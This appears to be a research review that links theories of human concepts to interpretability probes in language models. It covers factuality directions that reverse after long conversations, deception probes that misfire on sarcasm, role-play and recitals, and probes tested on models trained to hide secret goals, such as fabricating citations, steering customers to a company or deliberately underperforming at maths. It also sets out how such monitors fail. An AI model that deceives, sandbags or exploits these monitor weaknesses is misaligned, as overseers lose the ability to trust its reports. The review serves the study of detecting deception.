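Dieciuc and Folstein review evidence that concepts are stable and evidence that they vary with context. People with semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of what things are, may stop counting a penguin as a bird and start counting a butterfly as one. This suggests that long-term memory is organised around typical cases. But in a 2006 study by Yeh and Barsalou, specifying a situation raised the correlation between two people's ratings from 0.45 to 0.70. When no situation was given, people had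 apparently imagined different ones, so some of the instability came from people interpreting the question differently. Dieciuc and Folstein propose a compromise in which long-term memory is fairly stable and the task determines which part of it people use. This fits most of the results, but they can only speculate about when people use which part.

Context seems to affect membership less than typicality. Hampton, Dubois and Yeh (2006) asked people to categorise things for either a technical or a practical purpose. The purpose significantly changed the answers in only one condition, which also implied a particular situation. People who imagined a department store, for example, were less likely to count a television as furniture, since the store would keep it with the electronics.

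If language models have stable concepts, some direction should keep its meaning while the rest of the activation varies with context. If they build concepts from scratch each time, we have no reason to expect a direction found in one context to work in another.

### A direction for factuality

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, January 2026) tests whether a direction for factuality keeps its meaning. The researchers used a language model to write yes-or-no questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and balanced them so that "yes" was correct as often as "no". They gave each question to Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, once with the answer "Yes" filled in and once with "No". They then recorded the activations on the answer and trained a linear probe on 90% of the questions to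 predict whether the answer was correct. Because they supplied both answers, they could also score answers the model would not have given.

To summarise how well the probe separates correct from incorrect answers, they calculate a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score before σ turns it into a probability, a⁺ is the correct answer to question q, and a⁻ is the incorrect one. If "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2 for the question about sound, the question adds 5 to the margin. If "No" instead scores −1 and "Yes" scores 2, the question subtracts 3.

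The margin stays the same when both answers' scores shift by the same amount. With scores of −1 and −6, the margin would still be 5, but a probe with its cutoff at 0 would classify both answers as false. So a positive margin doesn't guarantee that the original cutoff still works.

In the first test, the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The researchers wrote the model's replies, which agree to this and answer two sample questions falsely. By the end of this short conversation, incorrect answers to new questions scored higher than correct ones. A direction for ethics also reversed, as did both directions in another model, Qwen3 14B.

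Gemma's own accuracy on general facts fell from 99% to 12% on opposite day. The probe might therefore have been tracking the answer the model treated as appropriate, which is normally the correct one. To rule this out, Lampinen and colleagues trained a new probe on both ordinary and opposite-day versions of the questions, all labelled by the facts, so it had to score correct answers higher in both contexts.

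### Conversations that reverse the scores

The researchers then gave Gemma two conversations that it had not taken part in, as though it had written the replies. One was a published conversation about whether a language model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Gemma's accuracy on questions about each topic fell sharply, while its accuracy on general facts hardly changed:

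| Questions about | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| The model's identity | 90% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | – |
| Chakras | 78% | – | 0% |

The new probe's scores changed in much the same way. True answers still outscored false ones by roughly the same margin on general facts, but on questions about the conversation's topic, the false answers now scored as more factual than the true ones. The conversation about chakras is the clearer case, because it is debatable which answers about a model's consciousness are true.

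A monitor that checked the probe on general facts during these conversations would have missed the failure, because the probe failed only on the topic under discussion.

The researchers found a similar reversal when they held the conversation about consciousness with Gemma itself, rather than having it read someone else's words, and changed the user's side as little as possible. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed a weaker reversal, and the 4-billion version showed little change. Contrast-consistent search, which looks for a factuality direction without using labels, was no more reliable. After the conversations, the directions it found often did worse than chance even on general facts.

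Stories had much less effect than the conversations. When the model's previous reply was a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the scores for questions about the story hardly changed. A story about a language model called Gemma becoming conscious had somewhat more effect. Unusual claims in the text are therefore not enough to explain the reversal.

A conversation could also reverse the effect of steering. Lampinen and colleagues used activations from just before the answer to find a direction that predicted whether the answer was "yes". Without a conversation, adding this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras or consciousness. After the conversation about chakras, it made "no" more likely, but after the one about consciousness, it still made "yes" more likely. A steering method that works in one long conversation may therefore fail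 in another. This experiment doesn't show whether Gemma uses the factuality direction, because the steering direction came from a different token.

### What changed in the conversations?

The scores for general facts hardly moved, though they should have if the model had come to treat something other than truth as truth. Perhaps its concept of truth stayed the same and its beliefs about chakras changed, as a person might be persuaded of something false. In that case, the new scores should persist when the model takes on a different role.

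Lampinen and colleagues prefer a second explanation, that the scores reflect the role the model is playing. They gave Gemma a scripted argument between two language models, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. The scores swung depending on whose turn it was. In another test, they added an exchange to the conversation about chakras in which the user asked for a review and the model criticised its earlier replies. This undid much of the reversal, though the margin did not become positive again. The role explanation also fits the weak effect of stories, since someone can write a story without believing it. Similarly, the American students who rated birds from a Chinese point of view presumably kept their own ideas about birds.

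A third possibility is that the direction always measured something other than factuality, such as how well an answer fits the conversation so far. In an ordinary exchange with a helpful assistant, the fitting answer is also the true one. Training on opposite-day conversations rules out directions that fail on them, but the true answer and the fitting answer may differ in many other kinds of conversation.

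The argument between the two models can't settle whether the second or the third explanation is right, because the answer that a character believes is also the one that fits. A character who knows the truth and lies about it would separate them, which is also why it matters how deception probes behave when a model plays a persona. The explanations make different predictions:

| What changed | When the model switches roles | When a character lies | If researchers train a probe on many such conversations |
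|---|---|---|---|
| The model's view of the topic | Scores stay the same | The model's new view scores as factual | It still follows the new view |
| Whose beliefs the scores reflect | Scores switch | What the character believes scores as factual | It may find the model's own view separately |
| Nothing, because the direction measured fit | Scores switch | The lie scores as factual | It may find a direction that follows the truth |

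The last column is the hardest to test because a probe trained on enough conversations might learn to recognise misleading ones and correct for them. The probe would therefore also have to succeed on new kinds of conversation. Lampinen and colleagues used only a few conversations and do not know what mechanism causes the changes.

### Directions that rotate from layer to layer

A direction can also change from layer to layer as a model processes a single text. In *Representations in Motion* (October 2026), Yang, Chan and colleagues compared how models represent true and false statements when instructed to be honest and when instructed to lie. At each layer, they computed a direction for each instruction by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. They then measured the cosine between the two directions.

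In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions were nearly parallel in the early layers where true and false statements first separated. From about layer 9 they diverged, becoming perpendicular and then almost opposite. Yang and colleagues call this "rotation" and measure it as the largest drop in the cosine between the directions from a layer in the first half of the model to a later one. A drop from 1 to −0.9 is a rotation of 1.9, out of a maximum of 2. The pattern held for many of the 156 instructions to lie that they wrote.

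The same pattern also appeared when the model was told to agree with a user's false opinion, and in a task unrelated to truth, where the model had to work out whether an object was to the left or right from another person's point of view. It did not appear when false answers came from a lack of knowledge. In those cases, true and false statements were harder to separate in the first place, and a single direction no longer described the difference well.

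The researchers interpret this as a process with two stages, in which the model first retrieves a fact and then transforms it to follow the instruction. This resembles a stable concept that context modifies later. However, the late layers may simply represent the answer that the model is about to give. An honest model answers "True" to true statements, whereas a lying one answers "False". If late activations differ mainly by answer, then

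v (honest) = μ("True") − μ("False")

v (lying) = μ("False") − μ("True") = −v (honest)

The two directions would be exactly opposite even if nothing in the model had rotated. A unit for "about to answer 'True'" would mean the same thing in both contexts, and only the label "factual" would be wrong in one of them. Yang and colleagues also left out cases where the model failed to follow the instruction, so in their data the answer always contradicted the truth when the model lied.

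To find the cause, the researchers copied the average outputs of individual attention heads, the components of a layer's attention part, from lying runs into honest ones. A handful of heads in the middle layers accounted for most of the effect on the answers, and copying their outputs also rotated the factuality direction. Copying the outputs of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. The researchers conclude that the lying and the rotation have a common cause, not that the rotation causes the lying.

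For explicit lies, a probe on an early layer might therefore still recover the truth. This seems less likely for the long conversations, where the scores were already reversed in the first layers where Lampinen and colleagues could read factuality, and stayed reversed in the later ones. But the two studies used different models and questions, and Gemma was less sure about chakras than about basic science to begin with.

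### When dependence on context is knowledge

Among animals, a cheetah ranks near the top for speed but only around the middle for size. A model that always placed it in the same position would fail to account for the attribute being ranked. Xu and colleagues tested whether a model's vectors contain this kind of context-dependent knowledge by ranking objects along directions for attributes such as size and danger. The predictions correlated with people's ratings at more than 0.5 for 48 of the 52 scales. Ranking clothing by age was the least successful.

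Researchers can project the cheetah's vector onto one direction for speed and another for size without changing the vector, much as people can use the same beliefs about birds to judge them from several points of view. A similar process could explain Roth and Shoben's results without any change in the concept of a beverage, as long as people also know what truck drivers tend to drink.

Xu and colleagues also found that relations between concepts were stable. They varied the example definitions that came before the one they were testing, calculated the similarity of every pair of concepts in each context, and correlated these similarities between contexts. The correlation with a context of 120 examples was 0.80 for a context with one example and 0.97 for a context with 24.

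Stable relations do not guarantee that a probe will work, however. Suppose the vectors for "robin" and "penguin" are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and a change of context rotates both by 90 degrees:

| | Robin | Penguin | Robin · penguin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 |
| After | (0, 1) | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 |

The two birds are as similar after the change as they were before it, but a probe that reads only the first entry now scores them 0 and −0.6 instead of 1 and 0.8. The probe could therefore become useless even if the model kept all its information about how birds relate to each other. A rotation of the whole space can't explain the conversation about chakras, because it would have disrupted the scores for general facts too.

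Researchers could repeat Roth and Shoben's experiment on a single unit to test whether its dependence on context is useful or an error. They would give a model the sentences about the secretaries and the truck driver, continue each with a particular drink, and record a latent labelled "beverage". They would need several wordings of each sentence, since adding even one adjective can turn off many of a noun's latents. If the latent responded more strongly to tea than to milk in the office, and more strongly to milk than to tea at the truck stop, its responses would match what people find typical in each place. If it responded more strongly to the donut than to the tea at the truck stop, no cutoff could make it a reliable detector of beverages there.

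## Does a probe for deception detect deception or its stereotype?

A typical grandmother has grey hair and glasses, is kind to children and likes to bake, but none of these traits makes someone a grandmother. Tina Turner and Whoopi Goldberg became grandmothers without fitting the description, and a kind, grey-haired woman who bakes may have no children. Laurence and Margolis use this example to argue that a prototype does not determine what a concept applies to. If the prediction about stereotypes is right, a probe for deception similarly responds to whatever usually accompanies deception rather than to deception itself.

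### Ignorance and error

People recognise this limit of their own prototypes. They accept that a plucked bird is still a bird and that a tame, toothless, three-legged albino tiger is still a tiger, while a convincing toy tiger is not. In the 1970s, the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam went further and argued that people can think about a kind of thing even if they are wrong about its nature or know hardly anything about it. Most people who have the concept of smallpox could describe only its symptoms, such as a high fever and a rash, but another illness could cause these symptoms, and a person could have smallpox without them. Gold would still be gold if a new gas in the atmosphere changed its colour.

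If a concept applied to whatever people sort under it, as a prototype theorist could insist, nobody could sort anything wrongly. If someone nervous in the jungle took a vine for a snake, the vine would count as a snake.

A better reply is to add hidden causes to the summary. On this view, people think a skunk has an inner nature that makes it a skunk and causes its stripe, so a black cat with a stripe of white paint isn't a skunk. Even young children seem to think this way. Susan Gelman and Henry Wellman asked four- and five-year-olds about things such as a dog without its blood and bones, and the children answered 72% of the time that it was no longer a dog. When asked about a dog without its fur, they answered 65% of the time that it was still a dog.

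Laurence and Margolis argue that ignorance and error are problems for this richer summary too. Most people don't know what the inner nature of a dog is, so their entry for dogs would be much the same as their entries for bears and antelopes, and would not make the concept refer to dogs in particular. A more specific entry may be false, like the old belief that smallpox was a divine punishment.

The addition also makes concepts less stable. If people's beliefs about measles were part of their concept of it, two people with different beliefs couldn't disagree about measles, because each would be talking about a different illness. Saying that their concepts are merely similar doesn't help much, because similar concepts share many attributes, and both people would need to share the concepts of those attributes. Perhaps a causal connection to the things themselves determines what a concept refers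 to, and the summary only helps people recognise them.

### What the label covers

Falsehood is a common sign of deception, but the same false sentence can be a lie, an honest mistake, a joke or a line in a play. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a common definition on which an AI system lies if it states something it believes to be false. Deception usually also involves an intention to mislead, and people can deceive each other with true statements. A reliable probe for deception would therefore need information about what the speaker believes and wants. But if nearly all the false statements in its training data are deceptive, a probe can do well without that information.

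A probe for deception is in one respect easier to criticise than a person's concept, because the meaning of "deception" doesn't depend on what the probe responds to. The probe can therefore be wrong, but researchers have to define the label exactly before anyone can count the probe's mistakes.

### Jokes, recitals and translations

*Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) tested two deception probes on replies that deceive nobody. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published both probes in 2025 for Llama 3.3 70B. They trained one on true statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or dishonest, and the other on role-play in which a character had a motive to lie.

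In the new tests, the model completed sentences sarcastically, played a game called "Wrong Answers Only" or spoke as a character with limited knowledge. It also recited, paraphrased or translated lies that the prompt supplied. Gupta and colleagues labelled every reply honest, so every alarm was a false positive:

| Task | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm, wrong answers only, counterfactual statements, recital | 87–100% for both probes |
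| Speaking as a medieval peasant | 96% for the role-play probe, 4% for the instruction probe |
| Speaking as an alien, paraphrase, translation | Below 36% for both probes |

In one test, the model plays an actor rehearsing the part of a student who says his grandmother had urgent surgery last week. The actor deceives nobody by rehearsing this line, but the probes flagged nearly all such replies as deceptive.

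The probes did much better on translation and paraphrase, where the model also reproduced a lie for an innocent purpose. This may be due to how replies are scored more than to any recognition of innocence. Each reply's score is an average over all its tokens, and in the published examples the model adds a comment about its wording to the translated or paraphrased lie. If 20 tokens of a lie score 0.9 each and 60 tokens of commentary score 0.1 each, the average is (18 + 6)/80 = 0.3. The published example for the alien is weak for a different reason, because the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country and the reply contains no falsehood to set off a probe.

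The tests contained no real lies, so they don't show whether lies would have scored higher than jokes. If so, a higher cutoff might have separated the two. Gupta and colleagues also caution that the result may not extend to other probes or models. Still, an alarm from either of these probes was poor evidence that the model intended to deceive.

### True answers from a conspiracy theorist

Von Klinski and colleagues tested probes on 15 personas who reject well-known facts, including a flat-earther, a Party member from Orwell's *1984* and a medieval physician. They wrote 1,486 questions, about 100 per persona. Three models answered every question twice, once in character and once as a helpful assistant, giving 8,916 responses. The researchers counted a response as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently says as its default assistant, even if it fit the persona, because users receive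 the same misinformation either way.

This label conflicts with the one that Gupta and colleagues use. The medieval physician who says in character that bleeding strengthens a patient with a fever is lying by one standard, while the medieval peasant who says in character that the human eye can see evil spirits is being honest by the other. A probe that gives both statements the same label must be wrong on one of the tests, whatever it has learned.

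Most of the eight earlier probes had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 when each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. But every lie came after a persona prompt and every true answer after the assistant prompt, so a probe could score well just by recognising the prompt. To remove this clue, the researchers put both answers after the persona prompt. The conspiracy theorist persona now said in one version that the Moon landing was real and in the other that the government had faked it.

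On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438. A probe by Alan Cooney and colleagues, which reads the model's activations as it answers the follow-up question "Did you lie?", fell from 0.901 to 0.328, so it usually ranked the true answer as more dishonest than the lie. Placing the true answer after a prompt it didn't come from does not by itself explain these drops. When both answers followed the assistant prompt instead, so that the lies were out of place, the two probes scored 0.819 and 0.991.

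The researchers suspected that the probes tracked things that normally accompany truth, and wrote three tests in which the true answer lacks one of those things.

- In the likelihood test, the model sees many rounds of a game that awards points for false answers, after which it is more likely to give a false answer than a true one.
- In the persona-belief test, the model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt says that the reply may agree or disagree with her.
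- In the compliance test, the prompt demands an answer in square brackets. The true answer to 7 + 6 breaks this rule, as (13), and the false answer follows it, as [11].

These are the AUROCs on Llama for four of the earlier probes and, in the last row, the researchers' own:

| What the probe learned from | Original prompts | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
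| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, plus orders to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

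A probe that had learned nothing about truth would score about 0.5, so the scores near 0 for compliance need a different explanation. Let t be 1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, and let c be 1 if the answer follows instructions and −1 if it doesn't. In a simplified case, the probe's score is

w₁t + w₂c

If true answers in the training data always follow instructions, t and c are equal and the score is (w₁ + w₂)t. Any weights with a positive sum then separate the training examples perfectly, including w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2. In the compliance test, c is −t, so the score with these weights is (1 − 2)t = −t. Every false answer scores above every true one, and the AUROC drops from 1 to 0.

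Von Klinski and colleagues therefore added examples in which truth and compliance conflict. They started with simple statements about cities and Spanish words, which earlier researchers had used to train probes, then added questions about chemical symbols with instructions such as to always answer "No". When instructed to give the false answer, all three models assigned it more than 99% of the probability, but the researchers still labelled answers by whether they were true. To separate these examples as well, a probe needs both w₁ + w₂ > 0 and w₁ − w₂ > 0, so truth must have more weight than compliance.

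The resulting probe scored 0.980 with the original prompts and 0.976 with shared ones. A similar probe without the added questions scored 0.885 with shared prompts. The new probe also scored well on the other models with shared prompts, reaching 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4.

### A better grasp or a shorter list of confusions?

Some evidence suggests that the new probe learned more than how to avoid the confusions its training data addressed. That data covered only cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, but the probe also detected false claims about the Moon landing and phlogiston. The data also included no characters with beliefs of their own, yet on Gemma 3 the new probe scored 0.999 in the persona-belief test, while the earlier probe it builds on scored 0.000. Correcting for likelihood and compliance apparently removed a third confusion as well.

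But good scores on the three tests are not enough to establish this. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000 for likelihood, 1.000 for persona belief and 0.990 for compliance, yet it scored only 0.171 with shared persona prompts, ranking the false answer as more honest than the true one in about 83% of comparisons. Conversely, on Llama, the probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompt almost always ranked the wrong answer in the right brackets higher, but it scored 0.901 with shared prompts.

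A probe could pass the tests and still fail. Suppose a third property, r, equalled t in every training example. The score is now w₁t + w₂c + w₃r, and the training examples require only that w₁ + w₃ exceed |w₂|. Weights of w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1 and w₃ = 3 meet this condition. If r becomes −t in a new setting, the score is −2t + c. True answers then score −1 or −3 and false ones score 1 or 3, so the order reverses again.

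Nobody has identified r for the "Did you lie?" probe on Gemma 4. One candidate is agreement with the beliefs of the character the model is playing. A flat-earther who says the Earth is round is lying from his own point of view, and the question "Did you lie?" may well lead the model to answer from that point of view. The test with Nora might not reveal this, because its prompt lets the model contradict her, and the model may barely adopt her view. This explanation would also fit the drift of factuality scores over long conversations, where the scores seemed to depend on the model's role.

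The new probe is probably better at detecting what the model normally treats as true, but an unknown number of confusions remain. It did worst on fictional characters, scoring 0.693 on Gemma 3 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that the model's internal representations may not fully separate facts about well-described fictional worlds from facts about the real one.

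Even a perfect detector of false statements would not detect deception specifically. The probe's training examples never required it to distinguish lies from other false statements, so it would presumably flag sarcasm and recited lines too. More examples could fix that, much as a prototype theorist can add another attribute to the prototype of a skunk. Each addition corrects a known mistake, but we still can't tell whether the revised version picks out the right cases.

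### Lies that the text does not reveal

When a model denies having a hidden goal, the denial reads the same whether or not it is true. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) tests whether probes can distinguish such lies from honest answers. To avoid having to define intent, it looks for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. The training data consists of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, in which the text itself shows whether a statement is false, for example because it contradicts something earlier in the conversation.

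The tests used eight versions of Qwen3.6 27B that researchers had trained to pursue a secret goal and deny it. One, for example, makes up citations when users ask about AI safety. In one comparison, two versions denied having the same goal, but only one had it. The probe separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995. The researchers had removed the models' written reasoning, so the wording didn't reveal which denials were false. The main test compared each model's denials of its own goal with its denials of goals it didn't have. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, just over 0.8 for two and 0.63 for the last.

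The probes also did well on Chinese models' answers to politically sensitive questions, with AUROCs of at least 0.98 for every model but the smallest. These results are hard to explain if the probes respond only to the wording typical of lies.

The probe detected lies that a reader of the transcript could not, but a much simpler method did about as well on the hidden goals. The researchers asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The median AUROC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe.

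The probe might instead be responding to a familiar topic, because a model that learned to deny a goal in training has met that goal many times. Results from one of the eight models make this less likely. That model steers business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs but behaves normally with users of the free version. When it denied the steering to business customers, the AUROC was 0.997 and the probe caught 94% of the false denials. When it made the same denial to free users, the AUROC was 0.75 and the probe flagged only 2%, although the model had the same training history in both cases.

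Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that, with free users, the model takes on a persona that believes it has no hidden goal. The probe would then be right about the persona, but an auditor who posed as a free user would learn nothing about how the model treats business customers.

They similarly suggest that the model with an AUROC of 0.63, which deliberately does badly at maths, may not believe in that context that it has such a goal. This kind of explanation is risky because it could be used to excuse any lie that a probe misses as an honest mistake, much as a prototype theorist might deny that an odd-looking tiger is a tiger. Here, though, the researchers have some independent evidence. The AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the bad maths. Activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's activations, also supported their explanation.

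Given the size of the training set, the probes may detect falsehood itself better, or they may have been trained on more of the misleading cases. On a separate task, detecting sabotage by AI agents, performance was still improving when the researchers had used all their data. Testing these probes on recitals and on true answers from a conspiracy theorist would help decide between the two explanations.

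### Different kinds of deception

A bluff, a forgery and an evasive answer are all deceptive, but they have little else in common. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained separate probes for 16 kinds of deception. They used the same true statements for every probe and changed only the preceding instructions, so each probe learned to distinguish instructions to be honest from instructions to deceive in one particular way.

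On ten test sets with Gemma 2 9B, the standard instruction probe had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single replacement reached 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each test set gave 0.797, but this figure is too favourable because the researchers chose the probes by their results on the same data. In a fairer test, they generated new examples of each kind of deception. The matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 of the 16 kinds. Chance would give about 3 of the 16 if the ranking included only the 16 specialised probes.

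The specialised probes' scores also fell into groups. Six probes, including those for evasion, exaggeration and forgery, had closely matching scores, with an average correlation of 0.85. Another six, including those for bluffing, concealment and outright lies, correlated less strongly, at 0.53. The probe for counterfeiting was in a group of its own. The model therefore seems to represent different kinds of deception along partly separate directions, though some overlap considerably.

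This means that a low score on one probe is weak evidence that a model is honest in every way. The model may still have a general concept of deception, since people also use different signs to spot a forged signature and an evasive answer, yet think of both as deception.

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that instruction probes detect an intention to deceive, because the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained only 2.5%. However, instructions differ in more than the intention they express, and one of the paper's examples resembles the failures with shared prompts. In it, a model played a Boeing spokesperson with orders to protect the company's reputation. When an airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes, the model answered truthfully. The standard probe flagged this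 answer as deceptive, perhaps because telling the truth went against the orders. The probe for outright lies classified it correctly.

Telling a model to deceive is a convenient way to collect examples of deception, but developers worry more about models that deceive without being told to. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) compared the two in Llama 3.1 70B. In the spontaneous cases, the prompt gave the model a fact and a reason to hide it, but did not tell it to deceive. The directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine similarity of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with 0.011 by chance, so they were clearly related but about 60 degrees apart.

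A probe trained on spontaneous deception detected instructed deception almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe trained on instructed deception reached 0.918 on spontaneous cases, while one trained on spontaneous cases reached 0.981. The gap was much larger when probes also had to classify the kind of deception. Those trained on instructed examples correctly classified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions, but nearly all honest replies. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that learns to detect them can also detect the more obvious traces of instructed deception.

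The pattern was different for steering. Subtracting the direction for instructed fabrication turned 97% of the spontaneous fabrications into honest responses, compared with 86% for the direction from spontaneous fabrication. There were few cases, and random directions had the same effect 35% of the time, so disturbing the model accounts for some of the change. Both directions came from the last token of the prompt, which was the best place to find a direction for steering even though a probe there could barely detect spontaneous deception (AUROC 0.604).

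## When can a concept readout be trusted as evidence about a model's reasoning?

Suppose a customer asks whether a warranty covers a repair. A language model answers that it doesn't, and a latent labelled "deception" is active while the model writes its answer. Someone could take this as evidence for any of four claims, and each claim could be false even if the ones above it are true:

| Claim | In this case | How it could be false |
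|---|---|---|
| The topic is present | The model is processing something to do with deception | The latent responds to refusals of any kind |
| The case falls under the concept | The answer is deceptive | The answer is honest, but the model suspects the customer of fraud |
| The model holds a particular proposition | The model has the goal of saving the company money | The answer is deceptive because the model is hiding that it never checked the warranty |
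| The model used the proposition | The model said no in order to save the company money | The model has that goal, but it said no because it was copying an earlier answer |

For most concepts, whether something is an instance does not depend on the model's beliefs. A passage can be about a bird whatever the model believes. Deception is harder to identify, because an answer is deceptive only if the speaker believes and wants certain things.

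### What active concepts leave out

The same active concepts can form different thoughts. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a system whose concepts of killing and of humans are both active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even if we know which proposition the system represents, it might believe that proposition, have it as a goal, give it some probability or suppose it for the sake of argument. These propositional attitudes lead to very different actions.

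In the warranty case, suppose latents for "deception" and "customer" are both active. The model could be deceiving the customer, or the customer could be deceiving the model. Each of these can also be negated, which makes four propositions. If the model can believe, aim at or suppose each proposition, the same two latents are compatible with 12 different states, few of which would worry anyone. Extra latents for "goal" or "not" would help only if we also knew what they applied to, and we can't determine that from pair terms like those in PolySAE.

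Chalmers also notes that a label may describe the model's behaviour instead of anything the model represents. Researchers at Anthropic found a latent for sycophancy that is active when the model flatters people. But someone can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy. Similarly, a "deception" latent could be active because the model is deceiving someone, thinking about deception, or both.

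Chalmers wants researchers to build a "thought logging" system, which would list a model's propositional attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. A complete log would be infinite, because every belief commits the believer to endless trivial consequences, so he suggests recording only the attitudes that are active or important. A more ambitious version would also record which attitudes led to which others, which we would need to know to explain why the model refused the repair.

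Some methods recover a few propositions. Chalmers describes a 2024 system by Feng and colleagues that uses one probe to find names in a text and another to find countries. A third probe matches each name to its country, so the system can recover the proposition that Greg lives in Italy. The system handles only the kinds of proposition that its designers chose in advance. Training a probe for a proposition also requires examples where researchers know whether the proposition is true, and these are easy to get for a board game but much harder to get for a model's goals.

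A concept readout is correct if the model's internal state represents that concept, and many philosophical theories explain representation in terms of information, use or both. On the information view, a state represents cats if it reliably occurs when there are cats. On the use view, it represents cats if it leads to behaviour appropriate to cats. Chalmers reports a widespread belief that neither is enough alone. Probes and labels provide evidence about information, and interventions provide evidence about use. Researchers have both kinds of evidence for the Othello network. When they changed its activations so that a probe classified a black piece as white, the network's moves became more appropriate to the altered board.

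Chalmers argues that interpretability can attribute beliefs and goals to language models even if they have no minds, because it needs only a weaker sense of these words, one in which even a thermostat represents the current temperature and aims at another. Another objection comes from Hilary Putnam's view that what a thought refers to depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. If Putnam is right, activations alone cannot show whether a model is thinking about water or about some other liquid that looks and behaves the same. Chalmers suggests that a description such as "the clear liquid around here" would usually be enough. That seems right for the warranty case, where we want to predict what the model will do and the prediction doesn't depend on such distinctions.

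### Four tests for a detector

We need a unit that works on more than typical examples before we can claim that a particular answer is deceptive. Each of the four problems with prototypes suggests a way to check whether a unit does. Researchers should fix the unit's cutoff before testing, because otherwise they could choose whichever cutoff is convenient for each test.

A lie is still a lie if it is polite, concerns tax law or appears in a long email, so a unit taken to represent lying should stay on when such compatible modifiers are added. A test of this needs a baseline of wording changes that add no information, since those may turn units off too. It should also cover several layers, because Bolik and colleagues found that roughly 40% of the noun latents that adjectives had turned off in Llama 3.1 8B, and as many as 80% in Mistral 7B, had been active at an earlier layer.

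Researchers should find atypical examples of a concept by applying a definition rather than by imitating the unit's strongest examples, which tend to be typical. For deception, atypical examples could include misleading true statements and silence about an important fact. Other people can then rate how typical each example is, and researchers can report the unit's sensitivity separately for typical and atypical ones. If a unit catches half of all atypical cases of deception, a test with 20 of them could easily give a result anywhere from 30% to 70%. A test with about 400 would narrow the margin to five percentage points either way.

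**Changed contexts.** The readout should be tested on the same questions and answers in other languages and genres, in role-play, and late in long conversations. Some questions should be about the topic of the conversation, because the factuality scores reversed for those questions while scores for general facts were unaffected. Each context needs its own results because an average could hide such a failure.

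**Paired controls.** Some examples should have the stereotype without the concept, and others the concept without the stereotype. Here is a set of four, with invented scores from a deception probe:

| | Nervous and evasive | Calm and direct |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Honest | 0.6 | 0.1 |

On this probe, deceptive answers score 0.70 on average and honest ones 0.35, a difference of 0.35. Nervous answers average 0.75 and calm ones 0.30, a difference of 0.45, so the score depends more on whether an answer is nervous than on whether it is deceptive. Any cutoff low enough to flag the calm lie also flags the nervous but honest answer.

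A unit that passes all four tests may still fail when a factor nobody thought to vary changes. For example, the probe that handled likelihood, beliefs and compliance failed on shared persona prompts. Passing the tests also doesn't show which proposition the model holds.

### How much is an alarm worth?

Even a detector that seems accurate can raise mostly false alarms, because honest answers usually far outnumber deceptive ones. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 100 are deceptive. All the numbers are invented:

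| Kind of answer | Number | Share the probe flags | Number the probe flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical deception | 80 | 95% | 76 |
| Atypical deception | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Ordinary honest answer | 9,000 | 1% | 90 |
| Honest answer with the usual signs of deception | 900 | 40% | 360 |

The probe flags 536 answers, and 86 of them are deceptive:

precision = (76 + 10) / (76 + 10 + 90 + 360) = 86/536 ≈ 16%

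Testing the same probe only on typical deception and ordinary honest answers would give a precision of 76/(76 + 90), or about 46%. With equal numbers of the two, as in many benchmarks, the precision would be 95/(95 + 1), or 99%.

Most of the false alarms come from the 900 honest answers that resemble deception. Raising the catch rate for atypical deception from 50% to 95% would increase precision only to about 17%, while lowering the false-alarm rate on those 900 answers from 40% to 1% would increase it to 46%. The honest controls therefore matter most when deciding whether to believe an alarm.

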